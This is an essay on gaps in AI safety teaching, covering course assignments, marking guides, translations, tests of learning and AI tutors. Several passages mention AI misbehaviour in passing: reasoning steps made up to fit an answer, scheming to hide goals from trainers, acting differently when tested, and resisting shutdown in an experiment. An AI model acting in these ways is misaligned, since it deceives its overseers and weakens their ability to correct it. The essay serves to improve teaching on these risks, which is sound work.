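Two exchanges in the *Call for suggestions* illustrate how to match people to problems. In one, a reader wanted a lecture on causality. Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the written steps may be made up to fit the answer. Someone trained in causal methods already knows how to investigate this by changing one step and seeing whether the answer changes. In the other exchange, Barak remarked that the alignment theory problem of how a weak agent can check a strong one's work was close to Barak's own background in computational complexity.

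Arkose used to do this matching through individual calls. When it closed, a commenter knew of no other organisation doing the same job. A directory could do some of the matching for much less money. It would list a few problems for each specialism. For each problem, it would describe a first experiment that takes about a week, the data and computing needed, and the result that would interest people in the field. It should also name someone willing to comment on a draft.

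Researchers who plan to stay in their jobs also need material organised by the tasks they already do. It would explain, for example, which dangerous uses to test for before publishing a model's weights, and what a paper on a new training method should report about its effect on safeguards. The 2026 bootcamp for legal and risk professionals took roughly this approach, but there seems to be no equivalent for the people who train the models.

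### Assignments and marking guides

*The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a three-credit undergraduate course with assignments on search, probability, machine learning and generative AI, but none for week 13, which covers alignment and existential threats. The weeks on bias and misinformation have no assignments either, so the reason may be that the end of term is crowded. Even so, a lecturer who wanted to set an assignment on alignment would have had little to choose from.

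*Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026) has since provided one good option. The course it describes opens with *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips and eventually consumes the universe to make more. Students record their milestones in a shared spreadsheet, then write two or three pages connecting the game to five ideas, including instrumental convergence, the limits of human oversight, and whether an agent that perfectly pursues the goal its designers gave it can be evil.

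Any lecturer could set this exercise next week. Its weakness is that the game's designer decided in advance that the AI would win, so a sixth question should ask which step in the game would be hardest in reality.

Another assignment in the same course addresses the problem of students letting AI do their homework. Students solve a puzzle with an AI model and hand in every exchange. They report the shortest prompt that gets the model to solve the puzzle without giving away the answer, and say where their own intuition helped the model or led it to a dead end. A student could have a model write these reflections too, but the logs would make that easier to spot.

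Organisers of discussion groups have better support. *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer Local Organizer Sign-ups Open* (2025) offered local groups templates, facilitator training and a choice between a technical and a governance curriculum.

Marking guides are the scarcest teaching material. Two of the best exercises that readers suggested to Barak have no single right answer. In one, a student proposes a safety method, another invents a situation in which it fails, and the first tries to repair it. In the other, students write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough to use. A lecturer who had never marked a safety case would need strong, mediocre and poor examples, each with its mark and the reasons for it.

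Some lecturers wouldn't use any of this. Barak says he has never been able to teach from someone else's material and has often written a textbook instead. Most people asked to teach a new course at short notice would probably use it.

### Theory after the introductory course

Since BlueDot dropped agent foundations, newcomers who like theory have had several reading lists but few courses to join. One reader complained in the *Call for suggestions* that no good resource clearly states what the hard part of alignment is, let alone how to do research on it. The Atlas team has considered writing a chapter on agent foundations, but Manifund's *AI Safety Atlas*, a 2025 appeal on a crowdfunding website, includes it only in the largest of four budgets, which is €183,000 for a year.

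Another reader had the promising idea of teaching barriers for alignment, which are arguments that a whole family of methods cannot work. Computer scientists have proved such barriers for the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Their proofs save people from years of work on approaches that can't succeed. The reader warned that barriers for alignment would be much less precise. One example is that if the first superhuman AI could do irreversible harm, any method that requires watching such an AI misbehave before fixing it will come too late.

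An intermediate course could take one proposed barrier a week. Students would write down its assumptions, look for a way round it, and do problem sets on the underlying mathematics. One week could cover the open question of when an AI could justifiably trust a successor more intelligent than itself. This trust would be like a weak chess player's confidence that a grandmaster will win, even though the weak player can't predict a single move.

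Barak declined a suggestion to include this topic because the Harvard course was meant to stay very empirical. That choice was reasonable for one course, but if every course makes it, the subject will have very few new students.

### Other languages

Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), a directory entry last modified in July 2026, lists only English as the textbook's language. But groups in Paris and Brazil teach from the textbook, according to CeSIA's *AI Safety Courses*. The 2025 appeal put a Chinese translation first and mentioned volunteers for French, German and Portuguese.

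The size of this gap is uncertain, because an English-language directory could easily omit a good Chinese textbook. The gap matters least for working machine learning researchers, who read papers in English every day, and more for undergraduates and civil servants. AI models can now produce a usable draft translation cheaply, but someone still has to choose one word for "alignment", use it throughout, and replace American examples with ones from local law and institutions.

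### Experts who disagree

The risk of one-sided material is greater in a field whose members mostly know each other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some language researchers are frustrated with newcomers to interpretability, who seldom engage with the mainstream conferences and so reinvent existing methods. It also describes a paper that compares research on scheming (an AI hiding its real goals from the people who train it) to ape-language research 50 years ago, when enthusiastic researchers read too much into what the animals did. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so this criticism comes from a publication fairly close to the field.

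The best current source for a class is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to its advisory panel. It shows clearly where the evidence is limited, but it combines the experts' views into a single account, so students don't see them respond to one another.

A better resource for discussion would take one disputed claim, such as "we can predict what more capable models will do from experiments on scheming in today's models". A supporter and a critic would each write two pages about it. Each would then restate the other's argument to the other's satisfaction and name a result that would change their own mind. Ten of these exchanges would give a discussion group enough material for a term.

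### A test of what people learned

Courses usually certify that people took part. To earn a certificate from CeSIA, participants typically have to attend 80% of sessions, read the textbook, join in the discussions and submit a project. The Atlas asks readers how well they understood each chapter, but readers can overestimate their understanding. *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* describes a course with written and programming assignments, but it reports the results mainly through a survey of people who finished the course.

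Existing tests don't measure understanding of AI risk. *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025) presents a test of general knowledge about AI. The questionnaire in *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026) asks whether people are aware of twelve kinds of risk, but someone can truthfully tick "autonomous weapons" without knowing anything about them. The closest model for the missing test is a concept inventory, a multiple-choice test of a subject's core ideas that can also reveal common misconceptions. *Towards Validating an Artificial Intelligence Concept Inventory* describes one under development, but it is for people with no training in AI.

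*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to write 1,503 questions based on the Center for AI Safety's textbook, but they were designed to test AI models. Each question describes a scenario in which an AI must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, and most students could pick the aligned one without reading the textbook. The same model could presumably draft 50 questions for students, which an expert could then correct.

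A useful test would have at least three kinds of question. The first checks recall:

> Without notes, explain the difference between outer and inner alignment in one sentence each. Then read this case. A company rewards a robot for every piece of rubbish it puts in a bin. The robot starts tipping the bin out and filling it again. Which kind of failure is this?

It is a failure of outer alignment, because the company rewarded the wrong thing and the robot pursues exactly that. Someone who defines both terms correctly but misclassifies the robot's failure has only memorised the definitions. These terms confused many participants in 2021, so the answers would also show whether the teaching has improved.

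The second kind asks people to analyse an argument:

> A developer sent a model 10,000 harmful requests, and it refused them all. The developer concludes that the model will refuse harmful requests after release. What does this argument assume? Which assumption is weakest, and what evidence would test it?

A good answer would point out that real attackers may be more inventive than the testers, or that the model may behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. A very good one would add that 10,000 refusals don't rule out rare failures even if the test was realistic. A model that fails on about 0.03% of requests would still have a 5% chance of refusing all 10,000 (0.9997^10,000 ≈ 0.05), and it could give around 300 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

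This argument has a reassuring conclusion, and a fair test needs just as many arguments with alarming conclusions, such as "a model resisted being shut down in an experiment, so it wants to survive." People who find every flaw in the reassuring arguments and none in the alarming ones have learned which side to take. A course could produce that result and still get excellent ratings, and no current survey would detect it.

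The third kind asks for an evaluation:

> You have two weeks and 60 volunteers with no security training. Design a study to test whether a new model helps beginners find software flaws more than an internet search does. What result would make you advise against release?

Markers would look for random assignment to the two groups, a comparison group with internet access only, and a threshold set before the student sees any results. They would also give credit for noticing that 60 people is a small sample. With 30 in each group, a difference between success rates of 50% and 30% could be due to chance. The question tests whether someone can design a way to measure a risk they are worried about. Professionals would do well on the experimental design before any course, so they need to take the test before the course as well as after it.

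Participants and a comparison group should take the test before the course, just after it and a few months later, with a different version each time. They should take it without AI. *The Wrong Test* (2026) describes research in which the advantage of students who had used AI disappeared within three weeks. Two markers who don't know who took the course, or when, should grade the long answers. Some questions should stay the same from year to year, because otherwise nobody could tell whether scores rose because the course improved or because the test got easier.

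### Keeping material up to date

An online textbook, a printed one and a list of links go out of date in different ways:

| Material | Who updates it | How often | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Atlas, online | One full-time author as of 2025, with contributors | Section by section, as time and money allow | Chapters waiting their turn |
| *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, in print | Its author and publisher | Only with a new edition | Examples and recent results |
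| AISafety.com's lists | The site's editors | Scheduled checks, plus corrections as they arrive | The material behind the links |

The Atlas is the most ambitious of the three. According to the 2025 appeal, improving one section takes at least 20 hours, and a chapter has three to five sections. Improving nine chapters would therefore take at least 540 to 900 hours, or roughly three to five months of one person's full-time work. The author also makes the videos, at about 40 hours each, and maintains the website. The appeal warned that the content "could become outdated faster than we can update it manually".

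According to Manifund's page, the printed book spends many of its pages on safety engineering, collective action and complex systems. These subjects change slowly, so more of the book than of the Atlas will probably still be true in 2028. But the book covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in a single subsection, while the Atlas gives them far more space, so a reader will learn less from the book about testing a model.

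Lists take the least work to maintain. Robertson says in *Bryce Robertson's Shortform* that AISafety.com used to update its lists only when its editors heard of changes, but now also checks each list in full on a schedule. The site shows when it last updated each page, and moved the date to the top after a reader said nobody would notice it. But an editor can confirm that a link works without checking the material it leads to. In May 2026, *Self-study* still included Arkose's collection of papers, well after Arkose had announced that it was closing.

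Editors could save a lot of work by keeping examples in a separate file from the arguments, each with a date. The argument that a system may learn the wrong goal needs little revision, but the best example of a model doing so may need replacing every few months. A lecturer could then see which examples were old and update a chapter in an afternoon.

The appeal put the cost of a year's work at €94,000, which would cover updates to all nine chapters, a new chapter and at least four videos. CeSIA's *Impact* projects 7,300 independent readers a year, so the work would cost only about €13 per reader. Finding a second person who can do it well may be a bigger obstacle than money because, according to the appeal, there is no clear career path for people who want to explain other people's research.

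### Whether AI tutors help

AI already helps maintain teaching material. The Atlas's author used it to search and analyse hundreds of sources for the chapter on evaluations and parts of the one on risks. Readers rate the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7, though the author was also more experienced by then. Someone still has to check the result against the original papers. One expert noticed that an Atlas talk left out important qualifications from two biosecurity studies. People also make such mistakes without AI, but a system that summarises hundreds of papers has many more chances to make them.

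Lens Academy, a free online course on the risks of superintelligence, has gone furthest in using AI to teach the subject. *We Started Lens Academy* argues that most AI safety courses measure whether students have read something, not whether they can explain it. Lens students answer questions in their own words, an AI tutor helps them improve their answers, and an AI marks written tests and spoken role-plays. Lens also defines its learning goals separately from the readings, as a test shared between courses would need to do. It has no admissions process and aims to spend less than $10 on each additional student.

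The most detailed account of the teaching is *Reflections on Lens Academy*, by one participant. They describe writing down everything they could remember of a chapter before looking back at it, then noting which claims they doubted, and finally answering questions. This changed how they read, because they knew they would have to reconstruct the argument. They also liked being able to ask the tutor about a difficult passage without leaving the page.

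There is no published evidence yet that Lens's students learn more than students taught elsewhere. Its first round had 20 students. *Learn about the risks of superintelligence*, an advertisement for the June 2026 round, offers only favourable comments from earlier participants as evidence. The participant who wrote the detailed account had already been reading about AI safety for some time.

Results from other subjects are encouraging but hard to apply to AI safety. In OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes*, a randomised study of more than 300 students, those with access to ChatGPT's study mode scored about 15% higher in a microeconomics exam than those without AI. OpenAI sells the product, and it acknowledges that short studies like this can't show how AI affects learning over time. Much of AI safety also lacks the agreed answers that an economics exam has.

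That makes a biased tutor a danger. The participant's course centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title gives its conclusion. Lens's founder says that the book isn't perfect and that the course will probably add other resources. Meanwhile, an AI marker that has learned from one side of the debate what a good answer looks like may give a careful sceptic a low mark. Lens could check for this by submitting pairs of equally well-argued answers that reach opposite conclusions and comparing the marks.

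Lens is also unusually well placed to test whether its tutor works, because it accepts everyone who signs up. It could give the tutor to a random half of the next round's participants, have the other half do the same readings and discussions without it, and test both groups three months later without the tutor.
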